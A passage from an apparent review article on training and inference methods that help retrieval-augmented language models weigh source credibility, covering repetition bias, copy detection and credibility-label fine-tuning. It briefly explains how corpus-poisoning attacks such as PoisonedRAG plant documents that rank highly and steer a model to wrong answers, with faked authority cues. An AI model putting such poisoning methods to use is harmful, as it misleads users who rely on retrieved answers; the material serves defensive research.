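# Training and inference methods that make language models weigh the credibility of their sources

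## Discounting bad evidence and accepting good corrections

Large language models answer many questions using text supplied with the question, such as web pages from a search, company documents, or statements by the user. The quality of this text varies widely. A model that copies whatever it receives will repeat errors and planted falsehoods, but one that always relies on its training will keep giving answers that were wrong from the start or are now out of date. Researchers have tried to make models weigh the credibility of their sources by changing the training, the prompt, the way a model combines several texts, and the search step that selects them. However, a change that makes a model harder to mislead can also make it less likely to accept a valid correction.

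Language models are usually given outside text through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and places them in the model's input before it answers. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems and defences against them, describes the standard form. An encoder turns the question and every document in a collection into vectors, lists of numbers that let a program compute how similar two texts are. A retriever returns the *k* documents most similar to the question. The language model then receives the question, these documents and an instruction, and writes its answer. A passage is one retrieved piece of text in that input.

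The model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it would answer from its trained weights without a passage. Passages are most useful when this knowledge is missing, outdated or wrong, but that is also when the model has the least to check them against.

### Relevant passages and credible passages

Standard retrieval pipelines rank passages by similarity to the query and ignore where a document comes from, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A false passage can therefore rank first. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) strictly define a passage as relevant if it logically entails an answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*,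 took a passage about the American declaration of war in April 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". By Li and Rawat's definition, the altered passage is still relevant to the question of whom the United States fought in the First World War, even though the answer it gives is false.

Credibility is how likely a source's statement is to be true. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) follows communication research in treating source credibility as the audience's attitude towards the entity that a message comes from. Such attitudes can be mistaken, so a model that reproduced the public's view of newspapers and government agencies would have only a rough guide to whether a given statement is true. Models may not even judge sources as people do. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports a study by Wan and colleagues in which models facing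 contradictory documents relied heavily on relevance to the question and often overlooked features that people value, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

The right response to a bad passage depends on what is wrong with it. A distractor passage is often on the same topic as the question but does not contain the answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a question about how British art survived in Normandy, paired with a passage on how Norman art survived in Britain. The model should ignore such a passage, but older models often did not. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models with a single irrelevant passage and no other evidence. Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer in 92.4% of cases, while ChatGPT did so in 18.2% and chose "uncertain" in 72.0%.

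An outdated passage was true when it was written, so its date matters more than its author. The model's weights may be older than the passage, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, lists updated information as a common cause of conflicts between passages and the knowledge stored in a model's weights. A mistaken passage contains an honest error. *ConflictBank* (2024), a benchmark of contradictory evidence, separates misinformation from conflicts caused by facts changing over time and from apparent contradictions caused by a word having two meanings.

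Someone who deliberately falsifies a passage chooses the error and probably also the question it targets. In what Tran and colleagues call corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the collection to steer the model towards a particular wrong answer. PoisonedRAG, one such attack, builds each document from a segment that secures a high retrieval score and a segment that leads the model to the wrong answer. Another, AuthChain, adds signals of authority. Attackers can therefore produce both high relevance and a respectable appearance, so neither is strong evidence that a passage is true. To represent false passages, whether deliberate or accidental, most experiments use counterfactual passages, which an experimenter has edited or written to support a wrong answer.

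Models from 2025 still had trouble with false passages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on sets of contradictory passages, about a thousand of which involved misinformation. GPT-5 answered correctly in 61.5% of the misinformation cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.6%. On conflicts between older and newer information, many with explicit dates, the same models scored 68.0%, 61.9% and 65.7%. Gemini's large gap suggests that visible dates help some models choose between passages, while plausible falsehoods offer no similar clue. Some of the false passages were deliberately difficult because they imitated the style of the surrounding scientific evidence, including its citations. The accuracy figures do not distinguish answers copied from a false passage from other mistakes.

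### How far a source should move an answer

Suppose that a question has two possible answers: an old one, which the model would give unaided, and a new one, which a passage supports. The model gives the new answer a prior probability of 0.2. The odds in favour of the new answer are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the model has taken the passage into account:

odds after = odds before × (probability that the source supports the new answer if it is true) ÷ (probability that the source supports the new answer if it is false)

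For a source that is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true, the factor is *r*/(1 − *r*). A source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, raising them from 0.25 to 4.75, a probability of about 0.83. A source that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5, raising them to 0.375, a probability of about 0.27. The same sentence should therefore change the model's answer when it comes from the reliable source but not the weak one. The break-even point is a source that is right 80% of the time, which is the probability the model assigns to its old answer. A distractor has a factor of 1, so it should not change the odds.

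Now suppose the weak source appears on three websites that copied one another. If the model counts the copies as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times, or 3.375 in total, and the probability of the new answer rises to about 0.46. That would be correct if each site had looked into the matter itself, but for copies the probability should stay at 0.27. A fourth copy raises the miscounted probability to 0.56 and changes the answer, and eight copies outweigh the source that is right 95% of the time. This is a practical concern, because Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse a model's preference between sources.

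In real cases, the model has to infer *r* from the publisher's name, the date, the style or the content. The prior also matters. If the model had given the new answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, even the 95% source would raise it only to about 0.16, and the model would reject a good correction despite weighing the source perfectly. Resistance to corrections can therefore come from overconfidence in parametric knowledge, which better source labels would not fix.

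### Two rates and clean accuracy

Judging a method requires at least three measurements. The false-adoption rate is how often a model adopts a wrong answer when the evidence supports that answer. The correction-acceptance rate is how often a model that was wrong switches to the right answer when the evidence supports it. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy when none of the passages have been falsified.

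In this example with invented numbers, four models each get 700 of 1,000 questions right without help. A tester attaches a false passage to each of those 700 questions to measure false adoption, and a true passage to each of the other 300 to measure the acceptance of corrections. To measure clean accuracy, the tester attaches a true passage to all 1,000 questions. We assume that a true passage never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

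| Invented model | False-adoption rate | Correction-acceptance rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every passage | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Copies every passage | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switches half the time, whatever the source | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Switches more readily for reliable sources | 20% | 80% | 94% |

Judged by false adoption alone, the model that ignores every passage is the best of the four, but it also accepts no corrections, so it gains nothing from retrieval. The result for the model that switches half the time is more misleading. A developer who started from the copying model could report having cut false adoption by half, even though the new model is only more reluctant to switch in general and tells good sources from bad no better than before. The gap between the rates of false adoption and accepted corrections shows this, because it is zero for the first three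 models and 60 percentage points for the last.

Which model is the most accurate in use depends on how common false passages are. Suppose they fall evenly across the questions. If 5% of questions come with a false passage, the copying model is right 95% of the time and the selective one about 92%. If 30% do, the copying model drops to 70% and the selective one only to about 83%. The two are equally accurate when just under 10% of questions come with a false passage. A method can therefore work as intended and still lower average accuracy on a mostly clean collection. However, the average doesn't reflect the risk to somebody whose question an attacker has targeted, because the share of false passages on that question may be close to 100%.

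### From ignored passages to false ones, 2021 to 2023

Research on this topic began with the opposite problem, that models ignored what they retrieved. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, to answer from one retrieved document. They then replaced the answer in the document with another name, date or number and measured the memorization ratio, *p*ₒ/(*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ), where *p*ₒ is the share of responses that gave the original answer and *p*ₛ the share that gave the substitute. On questions close to the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to 50% or more for the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. Adding altered passages to the training set cut the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% on one such group of questions, and accuracy on unaltered news questions from outside the training data rose from 21.4% to 25.8%.

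The altered passages stood in for updates to the model's knowledge, so copying them counted as success. Because the passages were false, the training deliberately increased what would now count as false adoption. But when Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a word, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They suggested that this resistance might offer some protection against crude misinformation.

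A year later Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that a system that took in up to 100 passages at once stuck to memorized answers much less often. Its memorization ratio was 3.6% on a standard set of search-engine questions, against the 27% that Longpre and colleagues had reported with a single passage. Chen and colleagues traced the difference to retrieval quality, since the right answer was among the 100 passages almost 90% of the time. Both results may mean that these models had learned how far to rely on passages on average, from how often passages helped in training, but nothing about individual sources. When the researchers altered only some of the passages, the models favoured the answer that matched their parametric knowledge, and their confidence hardly fell.

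Li and colleagues then trained models both to follow relevant passages and to ignore irrelevant ones, with parametric knowledge ranked between the two in a fixed order. They left the handling of relevant but untrustworthy passages for future work.

In 2023, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting an answer that contradicted the model's original one. They suspected that swapping words in a passage made the text too incoherent to convince anyone, as when a passage says London is the capital of the United States and has the Washington Monument. With two of the fluent passages as the only evidence, GPT-4 kept its original answer in 8.9% of the cases where it chose either answer, and ChatGPT did so in 3.7%. With one passage on each side, the figures rose to 65.4% and 43.0%. Both models readily accepted unopposed evidence, but relied much more on what they already knew when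 something in the input agreed with it.

How worrying that is depends on whether the model or the opposing passage was right, which the ratio does not measure. Without evidence, GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the original set of questions wrongly, and Xie and colleagues kept such cases in the experiment. Some of the opposing passages were therefore true, so a low ratio combines accepted corrections with adopted falsehoods.

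In 2024, Xu and colleagues similarly criticized the remedies for pursuing contradictory goals. Some methods taught models to follow the passages and others taught models to distrust them, because neither group distinguished cases where the model's parametric knowledge was outdated from cases where the passages were false.

### Where a method can act

Either the model itself weighs the sources (model-side methods) or software removes, reorders or reweights them for it (pipeline-side methods). On the model side, developers can change the training data, for instance by adding false and irrelevant passages together with the answers they want, or change the reward, the score that steers learning. Tran and colleagues describe reward-based training in which the model learns to prefer lines of reasoning that resolve a conflict correctly. Changing the data or the reward requires access to the model's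 weights. Prompting works without that access, and developers can use it to warn the model about misinformation or ask it to compare a passage with what it already knows.

Other methods intervene while the model is computing its answer. Context-aware decoding, which Xu and colleagues class among the methods for following passages, compares the probabilities of possible next words with and without the passages and amplifies the difference. This strengthens a passage's influence whether or not it is true, so the method would need some measure of credibility to help here. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next word, allows finer control. Tran and colleagues cite a defence that drops passages receiving an abnormally large share of attention. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's internal activations so that it draws more evenly on all the passages,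 and report better accuracy on conflicts. Their method corrects a bias towards whichever passage comes first, but it does not favour the more credible passage. If three passages were copies of one weak source, weighting them evenly with the rest would be wrong.

Software in the retrieval pipeline can adjust a document's retrieval score according to its source, or remove a suspect passage before the model receives it. The model then does not need to be good at judging sources, but it also cannot use a true correction that the filter has removed. Letting the model judge sources avoids that loss, provided that information about a source affects its answers.

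## What models do with source names, and fine-tuning against repetition

Naming a source changes the answers of many language models, even when they know nothing about the source. Schuster and colleagues tested this in 13 models by asking about fictional people, places and products and supplying two contradictory answers from two invented sources. They also found that models could favor a less credible source over a more credible one if its statement appeared twice, and they trained a model to avoid this.

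### Invented facts from invented sources

With real facts, a model might choose the answer it learned in training, so the researchers used 373 fictional entities from NeoQA, an existing dataset of invented news events. They changed one attribute of an entity at a time to create an equally plausible alternative. They shifted most numbers by up to 20%, picked eye colours from a list, and used a language model to propose new professions and architects. One of the researchers checked all the alternatives by hand.

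This produced 7,440 conflict pairs, each with two tables that differ in one value. For example, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gives it as 14 August 1987. When no sources were named, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version had much advantage.

The sources were government agencies ("Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), newspapers, private persons and social media users ("@GrantedMortal7505"). The newspaper names followed the patterns of real American titles but used fictional places. A model could thus identify the type of source from its name but had no information about that source's record. The models come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, have 3 to 72 billion parameters, and date from 2024 and early 2025. All are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and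 read the probability they assign to each possible answer.

Each prompt contained the two tables, a question and two options, A and B, and asked for the letter alone. For the answer in table A, the metric is:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

The researchers first rescaled the probabilities of A and B to add up to one. If naming a government agency as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.62, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because many models favour a table just for coming first or second.

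The metric makes models with a strong position bias look less sensitive to sources. Suppose a source's name triples the odds that a model chooses its answer. In a model without position bias, the probability of choosing that answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75, a preference of 25 points. In a model that gives 0.90 to whichever table comes first, the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.96 when the source's table is first and from 0.10 to 0.25 when it is second, an average of 11 points. Schuster and colleagues found that models with more position bias had weaker source preferences, and they regard their estimates as conservative. The direction of a preference is therefore more informative than a comparison of its size between models.

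### Government first, individuals last

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", even when the source was a random username. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above persons and social media users. A voting procedure that combined the models' rankings put government agencies first and newspapers second. The models' rankings agreed closely, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined ranking stayed the same with a reworded instruction, different answer symbols and a prompt that drew less attention to sources.

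All the models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the size of the numbers alone did not explain it. Academic titles, age, gender and a newspaper's closeness to the events had only weak effects.

Attackers can easily fake these cues. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the text authenticates that origin.

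Declining to answer would often have been reasonable, because the two values were equally plausible and the sources were unknown. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still rarely chose it. All three OLMo 2 models, Qwen2.5 7B and the two smaller Llama models gave it a probability of less than 4%. Without named sources, some larger models gave it a much higher probability, including Qwen2.5 32B (59.4%) and Llama 3.1 70B (43.9%). Adding source names lowered Qwen2.5 32B's probability to 45.8% but raised Qwen2.5 14B's from 46.2% to 55.9%. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

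### Asking a model which source it trusts

A simpler method is to ask models how credible a source is. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had three models label 2,302 news sites as reliable or unreliable and compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. The models also had to give each outlet's political orientation and keywords explaining their verdict. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared a vision-language model's credibility scores for eight news brands with professional ratings and found a correlation of 0.88. With so few brands, the confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00.

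A model that rates outlets well when asked may not use those ratings when it answers other questions. Schuster and colleagues tested this by asking the same 13 models which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any tables to read. They covered 15 contrasts, such as newspaper against person or high against low circulation, which gave 195 comparisons between stated and actual preferences. The stated preference was significantly stronger than the actual one and in the same direction in 139 comparisons, and significantly reversed in 38.

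Many of the reversals came from models that had been outliers. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favoured young people over old ones when choosing between tables, but their answers to direct questions showed the opposite preference. Agreement between models rose from 0.59 to 0.77 under direct questioning, which suggests that direct questions elicit conventional answers. A developer who audited these models with such questions would usually overestimate the influence of credibility, and would get its direction wrong in about one case in five.

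Source names can also have too much influence. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve models from six providers and found that a model's preference for a source sometimes completely overrode the content. Simple prompts often failed to correct this.

### One source twice, or two sources once

Earlier experiments had shown that models tend to follow the majority of the passages. That could mean that they count sources, or just that they respond to seeing the same text more often. Schuster and colleagues separated the two by setting one table from a more credible source against three different arrangements:

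| Arrangement | Opposing evidence | Distinct opposing sources |
|---|---|---|
| One-table majority | One table with two usernames attached | 2 |
| Two-table majority | Two identical tables, each with a different username | 2 |
| Repetition | The same table twice, with the same username | 1 |

Although the repeated table adds no evidence, it often reversed the ranking. Credibility still had some effect, but less than repetition.

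Without repetition, Gemma 3 4B preferred government agencies to social media users by 3.4 points. The researchers report that showing the social media user's table twice shifted this preference by 30.8 points, which implies that the model then preferred the user by about 27 points. Against a table with no source, repetition turned the agency's lead of 29.4 points into a deficit of about 16.

Telling the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility reduced the effect. Adding that simple repetition should not influence the choice worked slightly better. But with either prompt, only Llama 3.1 70B consistently returned to its original ranking. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which had models act as users of a simulated social network, found four distinct patterns in how models respond to repetition. In one, perceived truth did not increase, and the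 models were mildly sceptical of repeated posts.

### Training a model to discount repetition

Because prompting was not enough, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's answer probabilities. Both the student and the teacher were copies of Gemma 3 4B. The teacher stayed frozen, and the student was trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and here added about 16 million trainable parameters.

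The training set had 1,500 examples built from only 12 of the fictional entities, of which 225 served for validation. Each example came as two prompts. The single prompt showed each table once, and the repeated prompt showed one of them again. The student then learned by reducing this loss:

loss = λ × KL(teacher on single prompt ‖ student on single prompt) + (1 − λ) × KL(teacher on single prompt ‖ student on repeated prompt)

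KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term preserves the student's ordinary source preferences. The second makes the student answer the repeated prompt as the teacher would have answered without the repetition. (The paper's own equation has the two prompts in the second term the other way round, which would teach the student to imitate the repetition effect. The version here follows the stated purpose.)

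Suppose the teacher gives the agency's answer a probability of 0.60 on the single prompt but only 0.35 when the user's table appears twice. The student learns to give 0.60 both times. The paper sets λ at 0.75, so preserving the old preferences counts three times as much as removing the repetition effect. A few hundred further training steps used only the first term, to bring the student closer to its original preferences. The whole process took less than an hour on one graphics card.

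The researchers tested the student on the remaining 361 entities. The training examples used only newspapers and people as sources, and the test used only government agencies and social media users, so the student could not succeed by memorizing particular names or source types. In the published version, the method reduced repetition bias by 79.2% in the best comparison and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

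Another version of the paper reports better results, from a training set that did include some agencies and social media users. The repetition gap between these two types fell from 30.8 points to 4.0, but the preference for the agency over the user rose from 3.4 points to 7.2, so the training changed the original preference as well as protecting it. Both sets of results compare the fine-tuned model, given the credibility prompt, with the original model without that prompt, so they don't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. Whether the method works on larger or newer models is unknown.

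### A preference without a right answer

Since Sarah Kim does not exist, neither of her dates of birth is true. The study can therefore show which source a model follows, but not whether following it makes the answers more accurate, and we can't use it to calculate the false-adoption rate or the correction-acceptance rate. The loss also contains no correct answers. The student learns from the teacher's preferences, so if the teacher ranks its sources badly, the student will rank them just as badly and do so more consistently.

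Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no single ranking of sources suits every context. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would get this case wrong.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge claims that had a right answer, with or without invented news reports supporting them. Some claims were false statements about known facts, and others were legitimate updates to them. Three identical reports from different outlets raised phi4's acceptance of the false claims from 7% to 24%, and of the updates from 5% to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rose from 6% to 31% for the false claims and from 6% to 39% for the updates. Repetition made both models more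 likely to change their answers, largely regardless of whether the change was right. Training that removed the effect of repetition would probably lead models to accept fewer false claims, but they would also accept fewer legitimate updates.

### Copies and independent confirmation

Copies are common in real collections of text. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. However, separate reporting by several outlets is real evidence, and a model that treated it as repetition would give it too little weight.

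Schuster and colleagues come closest to testing this when they compare the two kinds of majority. After fine-tuning, the model treated the one-table and two-table majorities more alike. That is an improvement, because both have two named sources behind them and differ only in layout. But a model that ignored the second source altogether would also treat them alike. The prompts also did not indicate whether the two users had obtained their information separately. The training examples are another reason for caution, because the extra table in them was always a repetition and never a new source that deserved weight. The study did not include a direct test, which would compare the fine-tuned model's answers after one report, after copies of that report and after independent reports, using questions with known answers.

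Experiments on models without this training suggest that the distinction is difficult. Metales and colleagues also used 80 false claims about invented people, on which the models had no knowledge of their own. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted as true:

| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
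| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 responded to both the number of outlets and repetition. Neither model's responses changed significantly when a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted differently worded reports more often than copies, which looks more sensible, although different wording does not prove separate reporting.

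Gemini 2.5 Pro also overcorrected when given the note. Three copies of one story should count as much as a single report, and the model accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, but with the note it accepted none. Throughout, the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note led Gemini to reject true claims as well.

Current models can make a similar mistake when an instruction tells them to count each source only once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes a test with an exactly known correct probability. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth one independent report if they are copies, but three if their errors are independent, even though they share a source label. At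 two intermediate levels of dependence, they are worth about 1.7 and 1.3.

When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and the mean squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased this distance by about 0.03 when the errors were independent and reduced it by about 0.03 when the reports were copies. The fine-tuning method teaches the rule that suits copies, so it could also make answers worse if the model applied that rule to separate observations. Recognizing which reports belong together may not be enough to weigh them correctly, since *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that models checking medical claims give too much credit to publications from the same clinical trial, even when they can recognize the connection.

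Software can instead group or remove copies before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, where the repeated tables were identical, but doubt that it would be as easy in a realistic RAG system. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured the effect of wrong grouping by changing only how the same words were divided into records. Splitting one source's text into four records raised its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the data. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points. A filter that mistakes independent reports for copies can therefore weaken a true correction about as much as undetected copies strengthen a false claim.

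Metales and colleagues tried the filtering approach on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of copied false claims from at least 57% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points. For Llama 3.2, acceptance of the false claims fell from at least 56% to 7%, and acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. The filter used two detectors because text similarity alone missed every copy that a language model had reworded. The second detector, which checks for names that the earlier report did not contain, caught most of those but only 17% of the derivative articles that occur naturally in news. Neither detector can identify outlets that agree on a falsehood and write their reports separately.

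## Fine-tuning on credibility labels: Credibility-aware Generation

A source's name is weak evidence of its reliability, and a model's preferences among sources may be wrong. A developer with an estimate of each passage's credibility can add it to the prompt as a label and train the model to use it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call this Credibility-aware Generation (CAG). Software outside the model still rates the passages, and the training only teaches the model how to use the labels.

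### From retrieval scores to explanations

CAG labels each passage's credibility as high, medium or low. To make training examples, Pan and colleagues took existing datasets of questions, reading comprehension and dialogue, and split the accompanying text into documents or single sentences. A retriever scored how well each piece matched the question, and the researchers sorted the pieces into the three levels by score. They used levels instead of raw scores because levels are easier for a model to interpret and less sensitive to small scoring errors.

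The paper reports about 15,000 training examples, but the table in its appendix adds up to 27,440. The lower figure probably excludes the 12,552 examples from PubmedQA, a set of biomedical questions, since the remaining examples total 14,888.

The researchers then replaced the plain answers with explanations. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled passages and the right answer, and asked it to explain the answer using the passages' content and credibility. They supplied the answer because they had found that models made poor use of the labels on their own. GPT-3.5 didn't have to find the answer itself, so its explanation might cite a label that played no part in finding it. If the retriever had given a low label to the passage containing the answer, GPT-3.5 would still have had to justify that answer. Some training examples may therefore have taught the fine-tuned model to go against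 a label, but Pan and colleagues don't report how many.

Fine-tuning reduced the usual loss for text prediction:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | question, labelled passages, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the *i*-th token (a word or part of a word) of the explanation. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. No term in the formula rewards trust in credible passages, so the model learns to use the labels only as far as they help it predict what GPT-3.5 wrote. Pan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, all released in 2023, in this way.

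### One label for relevance, age and source

In training, the labels reflected relevance alone. For testing, Pan and colleagues defined credibility more broadly:

Cred = min(max(R − floor(T/threshold), 1), S)

R is the passage's relevance and S is the reliability of its source, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the time between the passage's publication and the question. The threshold is how long news on the question stays current. A language model chose it from five options between one week and six months, and the researchers took the majority answer from three attempts. "Floor" means rounding down, so a passage loses one level of relevance for every full threshold period between its publication and the question.

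When a highly relevant passage is exactly one threshold old, its relevance falls from 3 to 2. It then gets a medium label if it comes from a strong source, since min(2, 3) = 2, and a low label if it comes from a weak one, since min(2, 1) = 1. After two thresholds, its label is low whatever the source.

The rule takes the lower of the two values, so a good source can't make up for age or poor relevance. A low label can mean that a passage is off topic, out of date or from a bad source. The label therefore doesn't show whether the model should ignore the passage or, if the source is usually wrong, treat the passage as evidence against the claim it makes.

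Only one of the benchmark's seven datasets combines criteria, basing its labels on relevance and date. Five use relevance alone, and one uses source reliability. The system prompt in Pan and colleagues' released code describes credibility as reflecting both the relevance and the accuracy of an article. But the model had no training examples in which accuracy determined the label, so any success with unreliable sources must carry over from what it learned about relevance.

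### Fake news with correct labels

The test of source reliability has 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes, each with four options and one genuine supporting article. For each question, a language model turned a randomly chosen wrong option into a claim, and GPT-3.5 and Qwen wrote fake news stories and tweets about it. Pan and colleagues rated the fakes low in source reliability and the articles from reputable news sites high. Because they had produced the fakes themselves, their labels match the truth much more closely than ratings of real sources could.

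The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly as the proportion of fake articles rose. The figures come from the paper's appendix. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.25.

| Model | 50% fake | 67% fake | 75% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no labels | 0.392 | 0.283 | 0.204 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, labels | 0.515 | 0.402 | 0.315 |
| Mistral-7B, CAG training | 0.679 | 0.640 | 0.613 |
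| LLaMA-2-7B, labels | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.213 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning, labels | 0.481 | 0.477 | 0.427 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, CAG training | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.442 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, no labels | 0.277 | 0.254 | 0.192 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, labels | 0.471 | 0.400 | 0.279 |
| ChatGPT, no labels | 0.340 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| ChatGPT, labels | 0.604 | 0.588 | 0.408 |

Mistral gained most from the training. When 75% of the documents were fake, credibility labels without training raised its score from 0.204 to 0.315, and the trained version scored 0.613. The trained version also lost far less accuracy as the share of fake documents grew.

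Pan and colleagues argue that models without this training are not very sensitive to credibility labels. In their main results, labels lowered LLaMA-2-70B's score from 0.430 to 0.279 when 75% of the articles were fake. But the appendix gives the unlabelled score as 0.192. The 0.430 figure is probably a mistake, since the model scored 0.277 with 50% fakes and 0.254 with 67%, which makes a jump to 0.430 with 75% implausible. If so, labels helped all six models that lacked the training on this test. Reordering the articles to put the most relevant one closest to the question helped five of the six even more.

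Labels did do harm elsewhere. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, they lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score from 0.312 to 0.176.

The trained Mistral model still missed 39% of the fake-news questions, although the labels pointed to the genuine article. Untrained models scored poorly even when the researchers discarded the articles with low credibility labels, so adopting claims from the fake articles is probably not the only cause of the errors. The scores do not measure how often a model chose the option that the fakes supported.

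### Labels or explanations

To measure the effect of the training itself, Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the same questions with plain answers and no labels. This comparison model's prompts included labels only in the test. In the main results, it scored 0.383 with 75% fakes, against 0.442 for the CAG version. In the appendix, its score is 0.427, which would reduce CAG's advantage to 1.5 percentage points, and it scored slightly higher than the CAG version with 50% and 67% fakes. With 480 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. So for LLaMA-2-7B, there is little evidence that CAG protects against fake news better than ordinary fine-tuning does. Mistral's gain was much larger, but it had no such comparison model.

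Even a clear difference between the two versions of LLaMA-2-7B would be hard to interpret, because one was trained on labelled passages and explanations and the other on unlabelled passages and plain answers. Writing an explanation may help a model work out the answer, with or without labels. It can also raise the score, because a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the CAG version's responses were more than 25 times as long as the comparison model's, which gave them many more chances to include the right words.

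Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much the reasoning contributes. Models without the fine-tuning were prompted to reason about the passages and their credibility. When 75% of the passages were fake, this raised Mistral's score from 0.315 to 0.394, about a quarter of the way to the fine-tuned version's 0.613. ChatGPT's score rose from 0.408 to 0.450, slightly above that of the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. Separating the effect of the reasoning from that of the credibility labels would require a third model, trained on explanations of unlabelled passages.

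CAG's advantage over the comparison model was larger on the other datasets. It scored 0.578 against 0.334 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 0.826 against 0.589 on recent news questions where 80% of the articles were outdated or irrelevant. This fits with CAG's training, in which the labels stood for relevance. However, the comparison model was weak on some of these tests. On RGB, which tests how well models handle irrelevant documents, the comparison model scored 0.663 with labels, while LLaMA-2-7B without fine-tuning scored 0.713.

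### When the label is wrong

An appendix experiment shows how much CAG depends on accurate labels. Pan and colleagues replaced the retriever's labels with ideal ones, which marked the passages needed for the answer as high and everything else as low:

| Dataset | CAG-7B, retriever labels | CAG-7B, ideal labels | CAG-13B, retriever labels | CAG-13B, ideal labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.562 | 0.698 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
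| MuSiQue | 0.340 | 0.626 | 0.408 | 0.656 |
| ASQA | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.525 |

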